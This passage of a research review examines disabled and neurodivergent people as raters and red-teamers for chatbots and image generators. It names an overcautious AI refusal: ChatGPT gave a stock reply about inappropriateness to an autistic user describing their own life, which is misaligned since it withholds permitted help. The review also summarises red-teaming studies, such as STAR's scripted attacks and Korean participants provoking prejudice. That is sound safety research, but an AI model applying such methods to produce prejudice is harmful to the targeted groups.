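In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built DiADEM, a neural network that learns a weight for each demographic trait during training, so researchers don't have to choose in advance which traits to study. It predicts both labels and how widely raters will differ on each item, and training penalises errors in the predicted spread. Race and age received the largest weights on both DICES and VOICED, a dataset about political offence. On DICES, predicted and actual disagreement had a correlation of 0.75.

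That result and Orlikowski's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Predicting which conversations will divide a group of raters is easier than predicting one stranger's label, and much of the 0.75 may come from the conversations themselves. Each version of DICES also has little more than a hundred raters, so a combination of race, age and gender may again identify individuals. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that their demographic model did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement, which suggests that the value of demographics depends on the material.

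For disability, the obstacle is simpler. DiADEM can weight only the traits that a dataset records, and DICES doesn't record disability.

### Asking raters what shaped their judgment

Raters can also explain which part of their background mattered. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this reflexive annotating in *Label from Somewhere*. They asked 30 crowdworkers to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and to consider how each had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They highlighted the passages that had influenced their ratings, tagged each passage with parts of their identity and wrote a short reason.

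Which part of a person's identity was relevant depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the skincare one. She also admitted that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended "to overlook those needs". That admission would help a company decide how much weight to give her view on accessibility, and a fixed list of demographic traits would not have captured it. Another woman drew on her own psychological difficulties to consider how people with mental disabilities see the world.

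Some participants also changed their minds. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether thinking about identity changed their minds or whether a second reading would have done the same. The instructions may also have led people to connect their judgments with their identity when the connection was weak. Arzberger and colleagues wrote both texts to provoke thoughts about gender discrimination, and neither was about disability.

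The method is slow and can be upsetting. Participants took 32 minutes on average to read the introduction and make two judgments, which comes to £4.80 per person at £9 an hour. Some found it painful to revisit memories of discrimination, and others wrote almost nothing. A disabled rater who prefers not to disclose their disability would also have good reason to write little, and a dyslexic rater might find writing the explanations harder than rating.

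### Belonging to a group or knowing the subject

In POPQUORN, politeness ratings differed only slightly between groups of raters. The emails they rated were about office business, not race or schooling. By analogy, knowing that a rater is disabled would probably do little to help predict which of two answers about mortgage rates they prefer.

Unlike race or gender, disability can change how much work it takes to read an answer. A long reply full of tables may take much longer with a screen reader, and length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement between raters. Disabled raters could therefore differ from other raters even on a topic like mortgage rates, for practical reasons that have no counterpart in the research on race or gender.

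The evidence that background matters is stronger when the text is about the rater's own group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues expected demographics to be more useful in such cases, and they cite a study in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. The gap in ratings of ableist comments fits this pattern. It was about 12% of the length of the scale, compared with 5% for the politeness gap between Black and Asian raters in POPQUORN.

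Assumptions about who will be offended can easily become stereotypes. In one example from *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), an AI model correctly predicted that a Canadian rater would object to a post attacking Canadians. The same method could lead the model to assume that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offence. In the POPQUORN dataset, however, women and men rated offensiveness almost identically.

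Even if disabled and non-disabled raters judge disability-related text differently, that doesn't show whether identity or experience caused the difference. Researchers could separate the two by asking blind and autistic people to judge remarks about their own and each other's disabilities, and by including non-disabled parents and carers. If experience matters most, autistic raters should be better at recognising condescension towards autistic people than towards blind people, and carers may notice some of it too. If a shared disabled identity matters most, blind and autistic raters should react similarly to both kinds of remark, and carers should react less.

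Knowing whether a rater's background changes these judgments would affect whom a company recruits, but it wouldn't settle whose judgment should count. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) give two reasons for sometimes putting one group's view first: its members may know more, or they may have more at stake. Carers could share some of disabled people's knowledge, but disabled users are the ones who have to put up with a chatbot that talks down to them.

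## What tone, directness and help do disabled and neurodivergent people want?

In several small studies, autistic adults asked for clear, concrete answers but disagreed about how warm, long or cautious those answers should be. Most of the evidence on tone comes from autistic people, with a little from people with ADHD or dyslexia and almost none from blind, deaf or intellectually disabled people.

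### What "direct" can mean

Many people believe that autistic people prefer direct, literal language. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) trace this belief to research in linguistics and disability studies, which also reports a preference for few social cues. They connect this preference with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, unwritten rules of conversation that speakers should be truthful, clear, relevant and brief. If someone asks "Can you open the window?", an autistic person might answer "yes" and stay seated, because the question is literally only about ability. Haroon and colleagues add that autism is a spectrum and that these habits don't apply to every autistic person.

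Someone who takes questions literally doesn't necessarily want blunt replies. In a chatbot's answer, "direct" could mean wording without hints, few words, criticism without padding, or specific steps instead of general encouragement. These qualities don't always occur together, since an answer without hints can still be very long. A rater who asks for directness may want only one of them.

*TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) tested a texting app with eight autistic people at an American university, who said they preferred clear and direct messages. They rated how much they wanted to keep using each of its three features on a scale from 1 to 7. The feature that explained the tone and meaning of incoming messages averaged 6.25, the one that predicted how the recipient would react to a draft averaged 5.88, and the one that rewrote blunt drafts in a softer tone averaged 5.13. Seven of the eight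 wanted to keep all three. The ranking could easily change in a larger group.

People who want others to be direct with them may still want to send polite messages. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, describes people who use ChatGPT to translate in both directions between autistic and non-autistic styles. The same rater could reasonably prefer a blunt answer to "What did my manager mean?" and a gentle one to "Write my reply". A company that recorded only that this rater likes directness would make the reply too blunt.

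Some of this softening is masking, which means hiding or changing one's natural behaviour to fit in. Haroon and Dogar report that many autistic people spend a lot of time and effort on masking when they write. A chatbot can save them some of that effort, but it may also make colleagues more used to autistic people doing all the adapting.

### The double empathy problem

Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they have different norms and expectations, so it makes little sense to locate the fault in the autistic person alone. He called this mutual misunderstanding the "double empathy problem" and thought it may even feel worse to the non-autistic person, because autistic people are used to it. The idea is still disputed, partly because researchers disagree about how to define and measure empathy.

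If the trouble is a mismatch, autistic people should get on better with each other. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which autistic people had high rapport with other autistic people. However, experiments with observers give little support to the idea that autistic raters would favour answers written in an autistic style.

In *The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*, DeBrabander and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to rate short videos of autistic and non-autistic people. Both groups of observers rated the autistic people less favourably on half of the character traits and on three of the four questions about wanting contact with them. But autistic observers' wish to spend time with someone depended less on whether that person was autistic. Studies with virtual characters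 have given mixed results. In *Autistic adults form first impressions from voices in similar ways*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that autistic and non-autistic listeners rated speakers' trustworthiness and age similarly from voice recordings.

Chatbots mostly communicate in writing, so the most relevant experiments removed faces and voices. In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, observers who could see or hear people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of non-autistic adults, even from a still picture. The difference disappeared when observers read only a transcript. Children may react differently. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* cites a study in which non-autistic children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children even when they had only a transcript.

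These findings are about first impressions of strangers, so they apply to ratings of a chatbot's answers only by analogy. Still, they are a reason not to assume that autistic raters will rate an answer higher for sounding autistic, or that other raters will rate it lower.

### Autistic workers and a job coach disagree about the same advice

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic adults to ask two chatbots for help with their own communication problems at work. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other was secretly a graduate student, who had consulted a professional about how to support neurodivergent colleagues. Each participant had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each one and scored it from 1 to 7 after each conversation.

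| Question | GPT-4 | Disguised human |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful was it? | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well did it understand you? | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would you use it in future? | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| How dependable was it? | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4 overall. With a sample this small, the true share among similar workers could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

GPT-4's replies to the first six participants averaged 205 words, compared with 153 for the student. For the last five participants, the researchers kept GPT-4's replies close to the student's usual length and delayed them to match the student's speed. GPT-4 still scored higher on all four questions, so length and speed alone don't explain its higher scores. But the study compared GPT-4 with one student typing under time pressure, and it can't show which style of chatbot answer autistic people like best.

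The participants' reasons were largely about presentation. Nine praised the numbered or bulleted lists and the detailed descriptions. Six mentioned privacy, which matters to people who have had bad experiences asking for help. One woman had stopped discussing work with her husband because his reactions hurt her. Five participants felt they had nobody to ask.

The researchers then showed the conversations to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students. She called GPT-4's advice to keep written records of a dispute "great, actually, perfect", but she thought much of the other advice could mislead. GPT-4 told one person to be approachable and start a casual conversation, without explaining what approachable means. It told another to embrace their unique qualities, although she knew that many autistic people get into trouble at work for those qualities. Its advice also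 tended to depend on difficult meetings going well, so a user whose manager refused a request would have no plan.

The autistic workers and the counsellor were partly judging different things. The workers could tell whether an answer was clear and respectful, and the counsellor could compare it with what had happened to her clients. A company that asked them only which answer was better would mix these judgments. If it asked separately about clarity and about the soundness of the advice, it would see where the workers and the counsellor actually disagree.

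Some of the disagreement would probably remain. Jang and colleagues point out that professionals often encourage autistic people to conform to workplace norms to some degree, while the participants wanted help that took their own perspective seriously. Whoever defines a good answer puts one of these aims first. A company that hired job coaches as expert raters would train its chatbot to encourage fitting in, perhaps without realising it had made a choice. But the participants' enthusiasm doesn't show that the advice is safe. Only one counsellor reviewed it, and nobody followed up to see whether it worked on the job.

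### What changes when a user mentions autism

Only two of Jang's participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It still suggested things like eye contact and smiling to them, though less often. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure on a much larger scale in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026).

The researchers started with 12 stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance, and for each wrote a dilemma with two reasonable choices. In one, the user feels drained after work and wonders whether to join colleagues for drinks. Six AI models produced 120 variations of each dilemma. The researchers then gave every variation to every model ten times with a sentence such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. They also ran versions in which the user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite, for a total of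 about 345,000 answers.

To measure the effect of disclosure, they divided the difference between the two rates by the larger one:

gap = |rate with disclosure − rate without| / larger of the two rates

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, advised declining a social invitation in 74.3% of cases when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% when the user didn't. Disclosing autism made a statistically significant difference in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and the effects were clearest in four kinds of dilemma.

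| Dilemma | Advice that became more common | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a social invitation? | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 |
| Try something new? | Stay with the familiar | 6 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Go on a date? | Stay home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 |
| Confront someone? | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

The measure can exaggerate differences in rare advice, since a change from 1% to 2% gives a gap of 0.5. This doesn't undermine the result on invitations, where the rates themselves moved by almost 59 percentage points. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

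The data only partly support the idea that the models simply treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted". Across the dilemmas, the effect of mentioning autism correlated weakly with the effect of claiming the stereotypical trait, with average correlations from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. In the dilemmas about dating and confrontation, mentioning autism changed the advice, but not in a way that closely followed the stereotype.

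Cautious advice is sometimes welcome. Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults in interviews led by an autistic researcher. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking a person out, while another thought the advice made some sense. A third appreciated caution because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. The researchers found that the same person could welcome caution in one situation and find it patronising in another.

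The participants also compared full answers to the same question asked with and without a mention of autism. Several liked the specific steps in the answers written for autistic users. One called the ordinary answers "word vomit" that didn't say much, and another wanted advice to be more direct and concise. But specific answers could sound clinical. One participant responded to a particularly cold answer by asking, "Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?", referring to the unemotional *Star Trek* character. An answer can address both complaints by leaving out filler while still sounding kind.

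Explanations affected the participants' judgments too. When they first saw charts of how often models gave each piece of advice, many assumed the models' reasoning was condescending. Some softened after reading a model's stated reason, such as concern for the user's comfort. The reason may have corrected an unfair first impression, or it may just have been persuasive. A company that lets raters read a model's reasoning should expect some of them to become more forgiving.

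### Friendly, plain or robotic?

Rizvi and colleagues write that earlier studies found a preference among autistic people for less human-like robots and chatbots, whereas human-like ones can please other users more. The evidence about adults using chatbots is weaker than this suggests, because Rizvi's 2025 dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, cites a 2010 publication about autistic children and robots for this preference. Children who are uneasy with a robot's moving face may not object to friendly text on a screen when they are adults.

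Some autistic users feel that ChatGPT is like them. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* quotes one who concluded that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI", and found that this sense of similarity helped users feel understood instead of defective. But people have long insulted autistic people by comparing them to robots, which helps explain the anger at the Spock-like answer. The disabled raters of ableist comments also found some AI explanations cold. Users may welcome a plain style they have chosen but take offense if a chatbot adopts it because they mentioned autism.

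Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 Americans who design or study robots, chatbots and other human-like AI. Two of them were neurodivergent, and twelve had not considered the specific needs of neurodivergent users. One wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly", and another found text-only communication "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer text. Some who had not studied neurodivergent users guessed at their needs, such as extra motivation from a robot. Six interviewees named their organisation's priorities as an obstacle to accessibility.

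Rizvi and colleagues conclude that makers of human-like AI often base their idea of friendliness on neurotypical habits. But of the 16 designers they interviewed, six wanted a serious manner, such as a professional tone that isn't too positive, and six wanted simplicity. Only three mentioned encouragement, and three mentioned compassion. Many of these designers would apparently have accepted a calmer, plainer chatbot if a neurodivergent user had asked for one.

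### Long answers, ADHD and dyslexia

For people who find long texts hard to read, the layout of an answer may matter more than its tone. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,653 of the roughly 55,000 posts and comments they had collected from Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. One person with ADHD, who easily lost attention and became frustrated with long documents, used ChatGPT to summarise them. A dyslexic user doubted that ChatGPT was much help because they still had to read its answers, while another had added speech to it.

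The posts show that these needs exist, but not how common they are. The dyslexia communities supplied only 441 posts, comments and replies, compared with more than 29,000 from the autism communities. All the posts date from before February 2024, and the main chatbots have since made voice conversation standard. Summaries may suit an ADHD user who wants the main point but not one who needs every step of a task in order.

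One Reddit user with ADHD complained that ChatGPT's answers were so neurotypical that it took many rounds of prompting to get something closer to their own way of thinking. This complaint would be hard to turn into instructions for raters. Carik and colleagues, none of whom is neurodivergent, acknowledge that researchers still have a limited understanding of what makes an answer too neurotypical. An autistic user's complaint was easier to act on. When they tried to discuss autism in negative terms, ChatGPT sometimes gave a standard reply about why this was inappropriate. The reply may have been meant to protect autistic people, but here it hindered an autistic person who was describing their own life.

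Dyslexic people may also want help with writing. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites LaMPost, a 2022 AI tool that helped dyslexic adults write emails. Its users were interested at first, but the language models of the time were not good enough, so their experience is weak evidence of what dyslexic people would think of a chatbot in late 2026.

The evidence on plain language and screen readers consists mostly of recommendations. Rizvi and colleagues cite a review that advises chatbot designers to use straightforward, literal language and keep a single focus. Another review recommends keyboard shortcuts, help with navigation and support for assistive technology. These are sensible defaults, but a company can't learn from them how much faster a blind person would find an answer, or whether someone with an intellectual disability would understand it better. The lists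 that Jang's participants liked could help a screen-reader user skip to the right step, but only if the app's code marks them as lists.

### Settings for tone

Companies could let users set their own tone instead of choosing one for everybody. As Wohn and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Gemini already accept standing instructions and can adapt to earlier conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI also added preset personalities to ChatGPT, including a terse one named Robot. That same month it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after many people complained that the replacement felt colder. The complaints showed how attached people can become to a chatbot's manner, but nobody can tell from the public complaints how many came from disabled people.

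Carik and colleagues found neurodivergent people writing their own prompts to change how chatbots respond. One shared a prompt for an ADHD coach that starts with the easiest tasks to build momentum. An autistic user whose mind goes blank when people ask questions rewrote a popular "life coach" prompt because it told ChatGPT to keep asking questions. Others couldn't find the right words to get what they wanted. Custom instructions will therefore help only some of the people who need them, so the default tone still matters.

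To make this easier, one of Wohn's participants wanted a place to enter personal traits and goals, and another wanted a menu to fill in by hand rather than have the chatbot learn about her automatically. A third suggested separate modes for speaking to an autistic or a neurotypical person. Several would rather describe a trait or need than say "I am autistic". A request for specific steps is also a clearer instruction than a diagnosis.

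Even when a model adapts, the change may be superficial. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* proposes a way to separate surface changes from structural ones when a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) mentions neurodivergence. For instance, adding "I know this can be overwhelming" to a long answer would be a surface change, while splitting the answer into short steps would be structural. The distinction is useful for testing tone settings, although a structural change doesn't necessarily improve the answer for the reader.

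### Where the preferences conflict

Even within these small groups, people wanted different things from the same feature.

| Feature | Reasons to want it | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Three of 11 autistic workers sometimes found GPT-4's longer replies overwhelming (Jang and colleagues) | Two of those three would still rather have the detail (Jang and colleagues) |
| Warm phrases | Four of 11 liked the conversational tone, including openings such as "Certainly!" (Jang and colleagues) | One interviewee disliked "fluffy" answers with little to act on (Wohn and colleagues) |
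| Follow-up questions | Four of 11 trusted GPT-4's advice less because it assumed facts about them (Jang and colleagues) | Seven of 11 found the extra exchanges with the disguised human off-putting (Jang and colleagues) |
| Adapting to disclosed autism | Most of 11 interviewees would mention autism when asking for personal advice (Wohn and colleagues) | One would not, because it might change how the chatbot phrased things (Wohn and colleagues) |

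The conflict over follow-up questions is the hardest to resolve with a simple rule. A chatbot has to guess at the user's situation if it asks no questions, but asking a lot of them makes the user work before getting any help. A chatbot that answers first, states its assumptions and invites a correction might satisfy both groups, but neither Jang's nor Wohn's team tested this.

Haroon and Dogar, Jang's team and Wohn's team also recorded ratings and opinions, not whether people understood an answer better, finished a task sooner or handled a conversation at work more successfully. A reassuring answer may be pleasant to read but leave someone unprepared for a refusal, as the counsellor feared. People can also complete a task without finding it comfortable. Most people with ADHD who tried Yotkov's rating page finished on time, but most also felt rushed. Comfort still matters, because people stop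 using a tool that annoys them, but preference data would record only comfort and not whether the tool helped.

None of these chatbot studies had neurodivergent and other people compare the same pairs of answers on tone. Wohn and colleagues came closest, with 11 autistic participants who each read three pairs, but no non-autistic people read them. We therefore can't tell whether the complaints about wordy answers had anything to do with autism. Length was among the most common causes of disagreement among ordinary raters in Zhang and colleagues' datasets, and many non-autistic people might have called the same answers word vomit. The answers in each pair could also differ in advice as well as tone, so a participant who preferred one may have been choosing the advice.

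## What do disabled red-teamers find that others miss?

Disabled people who tested chatbots and image generators found patronising stereotypes, missing information and assistive equipment that would be unsafe in real life. It is less certain that other testers would have missed these faults, because none of the disability studies gave non-disabled people the same task. The best comparison of testers from inside and outside a group matched them by race and gender rather than disability. In most of the disability cases, people used a system normally or judged its output rather than attacking it as red-teamers do.

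### Patronising stories from ordinary prompts

In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked 56 disabled adults to talk to a Google dialogue model about disability, in 19 online focus groups of about three people. Each group started with three set prompts, such as a request for a story about a disabled person completing a task, and then continued the conversation. The researchers worded the prompts to get detailed answers without trying to provoke offensive ones. They paid each participant $450 for about three hours, partly because the answers could be distressing.

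When a prompt named no particular disability, the model mostly wrote about wheelchairs and missing limbs. One group asked about invisible disabilities and still got a story about a girl with no arms or legs. In another story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In a third, a man without legs became a successful comedian and could therefore buy two new legs.

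Many non-disabled people would probably find these stories odd too, but other faults take more knowledge to notice. Participants pointed out that the model gave blind characters a "stick" or "cane" instead of a white cane. They also objected when friends in the stories lifted a character out of a wheelchair without asking. One wheelchair user connected this with shoppers who push his chair out of their way.

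Participants rarely called the answers offensive or toxic. They wanted to keep those labels for the worst cases but suggested 33 others, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy". A company that asked raters only about toxicity could therefore record most of these answers as harmless. Several participants excused the model because it was only AI, so low expectations may also have made participants lenient.

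Twenty participants were blind and 19 had difficulty with mobility, but only 11 had difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, and only five had difficulty reading. The screening survey didn't list autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Gadiraju and colleagues list a vocabulary of harms, advice on annotation guidelines and design recommendations as their contributions, but not a changed model. Participants blamed the training data for the stereotypes, which is plausible, but they had no way to check.

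### Blind testers and blurred faces

A much larger trial began in March 2023, when OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, started developing Be My AI, an app that uses GPT-4's image features to describe photos a blind person takes with a phone. OpenAI reports in its *GPTV System Card* (2023) that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the app until early August to improve its safety and user experience, and that by September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

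The testers' best-documented complaint was that OpenAI's system could blur faces or leave them out of its descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) describes this as frustrating and disappointing for users who wanted the information a sighted person gets by looking. A sighted red-teamer checking for privacy problems might well have recorded the missing description as a success.

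Both views are reasonable. The person in the photo may not want a company's software to analyse their face, while the blind user only wants to know what everyone else in the room can see. Blind testers can show a developer what a safeguard keeps them from learning, but the developer still has to weigh that against other people's privacy.

Blind testers are less likely than sighted testers to notice when a fluent description includes something that isn't in the picture. They can catch some of these errors by touch or from what they already know about the scene, but they need a sighted person to catch the rest. A team of blind and sighted testers would find more faults than either group alone.

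*Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (Be My Eyes, 2023) reports that more than 19,000 blind and low-vision people had tested Be My AI by the time of the announcement. Be My Eyes credits them with contributing to the app's design and function. This general acknowledgement doesn't show which faults OpenAI fixed because of them. The large number of testers shows demand for the tool but doesn't establish how much they influenced it.

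### Image generators and an unsafe footstool

Twenty-five disabled people in eight focus groups found similar stereotypes in the output of image generators, which kept reducing each disability to a stock character (Mack, 2024, *They only care to show us the wheelchair*).

Microsoft has since worked with disability organisations on what a good picture of disabled people would show. The project began with an internal review, which Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. Two disability experts checked the images that a generator produced for 662 prompts, 612 harmless and 50 adversarial, covering ten types of disability, including neurodiversity. Images of people with dwarfism and of blind and low-vision people had higher rates of defects.

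Microsoft then paid three organisations to take part for three months. One represents Kenyans with vision impairments, another Kenyans of short stature, and the third Americans with dwarfism. A project lead from each spent three days a week on the work, consulted members and put together a library of 400 photos showing how the community wanted to be seen. The leads also rated about 300 AI-generated images each, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

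One of these images showed a teacher of short stature at a blackboard. The project lead thought the teacher looked more like a child in a uniform. She also saw that someone could easily fall off the footstool. The stools she knew fold up and have an extra step. A reviewer who only checked whether the picture included a stool would have passed it. Automated checks can be worse. Thieme and colleagues cite research in which common scoring methods rewarded pictures of Braille displays that looked like sheets of paper.

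Project leads missed things too. The lead for the Kenyan vision organisation had assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm, until he visited rural areas and met many who did. At an earlier workshop, members from Nairobi had worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. If Microsoft had consulted only the Nairobi members, its idea of a good picture might have left out the farmers.

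*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* later used the ratings in an experiment, training a separate AI scorer for each organisation to predict its lead's ratings.

In this 2026 follow-up, the researchers compared the scorers' rankings of new images with the leads' rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The scorers reached 0.22 for the Kenyan vision organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature organisation and 0.50 for the American one. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead put two images in the same order 75% of the time, and 0.22 means 61%. The same AI model without this training scored about 0. The best off-the-shelf measure also did worse than the scorers, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

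The researchers then simulated a filter that would hide poor images from users. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the images the leads had rated bad. The trained scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones. If half of a generator's images were bad, and the filter kept 80% of the good images and 35% of the bad, about 30% of the images users saw would still be bad. Microsoft didn't add the filter to a product as part of the study.

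Other organisations are building similar libraries. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation* describes two datasets from the prosthetics company Ottobock, which show people with limb differences as parents, colleagues, friends and athletes. The pictures can improve an image generator only if its developer uses them for training or testing.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same task

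STAR, the Google DeepMind red-teaming study, is the best controlled comparison of people inside and outside a targeted group. Weidinger and colleagues gave each attacker computer-generated instructions that specified which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of the target group to carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

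Two annotators then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict. For conversations about a particular group, the annotators normally belonged to that group, but the researchers also assigned some outsiders for comparison.

| Result | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
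|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked the hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators marked the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Annotators marked a rule broken, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attackers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups didn't really differ. In-group annotators were stricter about hate speech, but the groups did not clearly differ on stereotypes.

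The paper reports the combined result for out-group annotators inconsistently, as 39% in its main table, 38% in an appendix and 30% in the text. Even 39% is odd, because these annotators marked 41% of conversations under each of the two rules, and the combined figure should be about the same. The real gap is probably closer to five percentage points than to fifteen. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of annotator, so part of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

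In-group attackers were not significantly more successful than out-group attackers. They more often got the chatbot to break at least one rule, but less often got it to break the rule they were assigned. They could still have a modest advantage, but STAR gives more support for using in-group members as judges than as attackers.

The annotators' explanations suggest that each group noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to accept a disclaimer as a sign of safety. By analogy, disabled annotators might be better at recognising an insulting compliment about disability, but STAR didn't test this.

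Weidinger and colleagues matched people only by race and gender. They left disability, age, religion and sexual orientation for later because more complex instructions would have been harder for red-teamers to follow. But about 44% of their participants reported a disability, so they may have had enough people to try matching for some broad types of disability.

### The emotional cost of attacking your own group

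Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how red-teaming affects the people who do it. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans look down on as less able. They didn't recruit by disability, so the results apply to disabled testers only by analogy.

Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce prejudice against people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The most common fault in the chatbots' answers was the assumption that people from regional universities were inferior. The answers also often presented discrimination as a fact of life instead of criticising it. Participants said they used their own experiences to decide what to ask next.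 They often asked for prejudiced remarks, so their success rate doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see them.

Participants' distress rose sharply, with an average increase 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven people would have felt worse afterwards. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, although the overall drop in group esteem was only just statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

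Participants could be hurt as much by succeeding as by failing. One was proud of a complete attack but saddened by the chatbot's answers. Another said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from so many people. A participant whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot call him inferior.

Even so, most participants described the experience positively. Many felt more capable and more alert to bias in AI, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. But people who expected to find the work unbearable probably did not apply, and the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Without a control group, the researchers also could not tell how much of the distress came from attacking one's own group and how much from reading hateful text of any kind.

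The researchers let participants stop at any time and still receive full pay, watched for distress, and provided a rest break, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. They did not test which measures helped or follow participants long term. They suggest that red-team projects should also count a good answer from the chatbot as a success, so that testers don't succeed only when it insults them.

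### Expertise without tokenism

Developers can use lived experience without asking people to provoke insults about themselves. Thieme and colleagues avoided red-teaming because it can exploit marginalised people and harm their mental health. They removed clearly offensive images before the project leads saw them. This protected the leads, but the scorers never learned from the worst images, and the researchers warn against relying on the scorers to detect extreme harms.

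STAR's results suggest another way to divide the work. If non-disabled people attack about as effectively as disabled people, they could do most of the attacking, while disabled people who want to take part judge the subtler outputs. Nobody has tested this arrangement for disability, and reading the outputs can still be upsetting. But many of Kim's participants wanted to continue, so developers shouldn't decide on disabled people's behalf that the work is too painful for them.

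Pay is one sign of how seriously a developer takes disabled people's expertise. Gadiraju's participants earned about $150 an hour. Kim's earned $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. The studies took place in different countries and years, but differences in the cost of living alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

Tokenism is harder to avoid when one person represents thousands. The American organisation in Microsoft's project has more than 7,500 members, but a single lead rated its images after meeting with board members and committee chairs. The researchers defend this with Coyne's idea of raters as authorities, arguing that the lead had consulted the community and represented its collective view. That is a better basis than hiring one disabled rater and assuming they speak for everyone. But the consultation missed some groups, including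 the organisation's LGBTQ members, and one person's ratings also vary. When the lead for the Kenyan vision organisation rated images again, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54).

Control over the work matters as well as representation. The organisations chose their own themes and vocabulary, which the American lead valued because disabled people are "very used to things being decided for us". In *Terms of Care* (2026), the same three communities created their own licences for their image data. The licences give them some say over how others use the images after the project ends, but don't oblige a developer to fix the faults they found. For that, a developer would have to agree in advance to answer each report and tell the testers what it changed or why it changed nothing.

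## Would more disabled raters change how the model behaves?

Hiring disabled raters in proportion to their share of the population could leave a chatbot's usual answer unchanged, even if they strongly disagree with the other raters. No published experiment appears to have trained one chatbot on disabled people's ratings and another on non-disabled people's, then compared the two. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments on gender, race, politics and written principles.

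### A worked example with direct answers

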